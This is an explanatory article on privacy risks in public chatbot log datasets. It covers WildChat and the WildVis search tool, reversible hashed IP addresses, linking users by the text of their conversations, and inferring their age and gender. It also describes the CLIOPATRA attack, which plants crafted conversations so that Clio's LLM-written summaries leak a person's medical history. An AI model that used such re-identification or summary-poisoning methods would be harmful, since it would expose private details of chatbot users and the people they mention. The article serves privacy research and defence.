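PII detectors miss many sensitive topics because they look for particular kinds of text, such as a name or a phone number. A question about a drug dose may contain neither, but it could still harm the person who asked it if someone identified them. The 15% figure is also uncertain. Mireshghallah and colleagues checked 20 of the conversations GPT-4 had flagged for each topic and found that, on average, 87% of the labels they kept were correct. They didn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 had missed. Their list of topics is also broad, and includes homework and fan fiction.

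The redaction filter in WildVis led to the immigration case. The audit suggests that the conversations the filter selects are probably also the ones most likely to contain details that Presidio missed.

### What WildVis adds to data that are already public

Anyone with some programming skill could already download WildChat and search it. WildVis lets people search it without that skill and returns results in under a second. Its combination of phrase search and clickable hashed IP addresses matters most for privacy.

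If an employee once pasted a work letter into the WildChat chatbot, a colleague who remembers an unusual sentence from it could search for that sentence and find the conversation. The colleague could then click the hashed IP address to see everything else from that connection, perhaps including medical questions. This would work even if the log didn't contain the employee's name, because the colleague already knows who wrote the letter. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no addresses, so the colleague could find only the one conversation there.

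A quotation in a research paper can be used to find a conversation, just as a remembered sentence can. Mireshghallah and colleagues changed names and other details in their examples. *Developing Story*, the revised version of the journalism study by Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), withheld the names of the two news outlets. Both papers still quoted users' exact words, and Deng and colleagues traced a quotation from each to a single conversation. Brigham and colleagues acknowledge that their quotations and metadata could identify the outlets. They included them for scientific rigour and asked readers not to use them for other purposes. Paraphrasing would have prevented a simple phrase search but given readers less evidence to check.

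The WildVis paper makes this step even easier by linking to all the conversations from the address in the immigration case, and to those of the user whose coding and email clusters it mapped. The published paper has no ethics statement or limitations section. Deng and colleagues mention privacy only in a footnote, where they explain that hashing protects users while still letting researchers analyse one user's conversations.

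WildVis may also give the public access to conversations flagged as toxic, which Ai2 now restricts. Deng and colleagues describe a public website with an option to include flagged conversations from the older data, and they don't mention a login or an application for access. The live site may still have its own check.

### Why a hashed address is not anonymous

An attacker who knows which hash function was used can recover an internet address from its code by hashing every possible address and looking for a match, even though the function can't be run backwards. PyPI, the main public index of Python software, acknowledges this weakness in its own hashed addresses in *Reducing stored IP data* (2023). IPv4, the older and still common type of address, allows 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion hashes per second, trying them all takes just over four seconds. IPv6, the newer type,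 has far too many possible addresses for this method to work.

PyPI adds a known value, called a salt, to each address before hashing it. A salt makes ready-made tables of hashes useless, but an attacker who knows the salt can build a new table. A secret key prevents this as long as it stays secret. Deng and colleagues don't say whether WildChat's hashes use a secret key, so their footnote doesn't show how much protection the hashes give.

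Recovering an IP address usually doesn't reveal a name, since only the internet provider knows which customer had it. But if the codes are made without a secret key, someone who already knows the IP address of a particular home or office could compute its code and look it up.

Even with a secret key, people could still link conversations by their codes. If a user signs one email with their full name and the redaction software misses it, every other conversation from that address becomes easier to attribute to them. Giving each conversation a new random code would prevent this linking, but researchers could no longer limit a sample to one conversation per address or follow a user over time.

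### Linking conversations by their text

Even without the codes, the text itself can link some conversations. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* The attacker in their scenario is an AI company that already holds conversation histories from registered users. Some of these users then switch to a service that forwards their messages without their names or internet addresses. The company still sees the text and tries to match it to a history it holds.

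To simulate this, the researchers used 172,509 conversations by 25,357 users from the later part of WildChat-4.8M. They treated the earlier conversations as the company's records and the most recent quarter as the anonymous messages, and turned each conversation into an embedding. In the simplest version of the attack, the company attributes an anonymous conversation to the author of the most similar known one, unless the similarity is too low.

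Some authors of anonymous messages don't appear in the company's records, so the researchers used two measures:

Identification rate = known users with at least one correct match / all known users in the test

False-acceptance rate = unknown users with at least one match / all unknown users in the test

At a false-acceptance rate of 10%, the best attacks identified up to about 10% of known WildChat users, compared with at most 1% for random guessing. In a test with 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown users, the company would correctly match about 100 known users at least once, but would also wrongly match about 100 unknown users. It might also attribute some known users' messages to the wrong person, an error that neither rate includes. A match could therefore guide further investigation but wouldn't prove someone's identity.

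The same attacks identified roughly 50–75% of users in a collection of conversations with coding agents. That test had only about 30 known users, and the collection has nearly four times as many conversations per user as WildChat. Pham and colleagues also rewrote the messages in a uniform style and replaced identifying details with placeholders. Neither made much difference, partly because a user counts as identified if even one of their conversations identifies them.

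The results depend on how the researchers defined a user. They combined the hashed IP address with the browser version and preferred languages. Someone who switches devices therefore counts as two users, which Pham and colleagues say can only lower the identification rate. But two coworkers with the same browser and connection can count as one user, and a match between their conversations would wrongly count as a success.

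A WildVis visitor doesn't normally have a company's records of named users, so the 10% figure doesn't directly apply. The visitor might have someone's emails or blog posts, but Pham and colleagues didn't test whether these can be matched to chatbot conversations.

A second part of their experiment is more relevant because it doesn't require known histories. The researchers grouped anonymous conversations by likely author and scored the groups from 0 to 1, with higher scores when each group contained only one author and all of that author's conversations. Their methods scored about 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups. If WildVis hid the hashed IP addresses, linking a user's conversations would be much harder, but not impossible.

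### Inferring personal traits

A long chat history can also reveal things the user never stated. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to remove messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then used it to infer the three traits from the remaining messages.

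They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's guesses for a group that are correct) and recall R (the share of the group that the model identifies):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For women, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The overall scores below are averages across groups, weighted by the number of people in each:

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
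|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model did much better than the simpler classifier on country, but only slightly better on age. Portuguese made many Brazilians easy to recognise. Place names may also have helped, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed them. The introduction describes software that removes names and places, but the methods section describes using it only to measure disclosure. The filter for self-descriptions covered age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not location. The country score is therefore weak evidence about what information remains after thorough redaction.

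The model's errors followed stereotypes. It often classed users as male if they asked technical questions and as American if they wrote fluent English. It classed 165 of the 360 women as men and placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Someone who profiled people in WildVis with a model in this way would expose some of them and misdescribe others.

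For WildVis, the country result adds little because WildChat already includes each user's country. The metadata doesn't include age or gender, so a model could add information by inferring them. But the donated histories contained roughly a thousand messages per person, while WildChat averages about five conversations per IP address. The risk is greatest for the few people who used the chatbot heavily from an unchanging IP address that they didn't share.

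### Consent, removal and copies

Besides two-step consent and redaction, WildChat limits locations to a state or region. Its creators also remove material after reports and redact it on request. Mireshghallah and colleagues alerted the creators before publishing the audit.

Open logs also have research value that is hard to replace. Mireshghallah and colleagues consider WildChat the best openly available resource of its kind. Their audit and the discovery of the journalists both depended on access to the text. If only the company that runs a chatbot can read its logs, outsiders cannot independently find such problems.

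But consent from users doesn't cover the people they write about. Brigham and colleagues found that one journalist had pasted in an entire private chat, which revealed a source's phone number and health information about the source's family. The immigration firm's clients were in a similar position. These people saw no consent screen, and they are unlikely to ask for removal because they probably don't know their details are in the data.

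Removal can also come too late. Brigham and colleagues reported the journalism conversations to WildChat's creators, who removed them from the public dataset. Brigham and colleagues don't say when this happened. Deng and colleagues posted the WildVis paper in September 2024, and their demonstration found 15 of the conversations. Either the removal came after the demonstration, or WildVis was searching an index built from an older copy of the dataset. The version of the paper published in November still linked to that search, although Deng and colleagues had also created WildChat.

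WildVis searches its own index, so deleting a conversation from the dataset doesn't remove it from the site until someone updates the index. Deng and colleagues don't describe a procedure for this. The creators also can't control other copies. For example, a University of Massachusetts computing cluster lists a copy of the dataset by Zhao and colleagues that was downloaded on July 18, 2024, from another user's copy on Hugging Face.

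Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled access to conversation logs, agreements that prohibit re-identification and profiling, and tests of what a model can infer after redaction. Controlled access would have reduced the number of copies of the logs but ruled out a search site open to everyone.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic took a different approach with Clio, its tool for studying how people use its chatbot Claude. Clio shows summaries of groups of conversations and hides the text. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how it works. First, a small language model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out PII. Clio then turns the descriptions into embeddings, groups similar ones, and discards groups with too few conversations or users. A larger model reads a sample of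 descriptions from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Finally, another model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more is acceptable.

This prevents the searches that make WildVis risky, such as looking up a remembered sentence or listing one person's conversations. But unlike WildVis users, readers can't open the conversations behind a summary to check whether the model described them correctly and whether they belong together. They also can't see what the discarded groups contained.

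Summaries can also leak private information. Annamalai and colleagues showed this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. Their attacker knows a few facts about a person and adds conversations written to make a summary reveal something private. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could recover the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers were almost always correct. The attack succeeded less often when Clio processed more conversations. The model that rates summaries for privacy also failed to detect major leaks.

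Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but questioned how feasible the attack would be. It told them it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that let outside researchers use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. Outside testers hired for a privacy audit could not re-identify any users.

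Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant conversations to read the resulting summaries. They think Clio's privacy depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations into Claude. They contrast Clio with systems such as Urania, which offer a formal privacy guarantee and don't depend on models to notice every sensitive detail.
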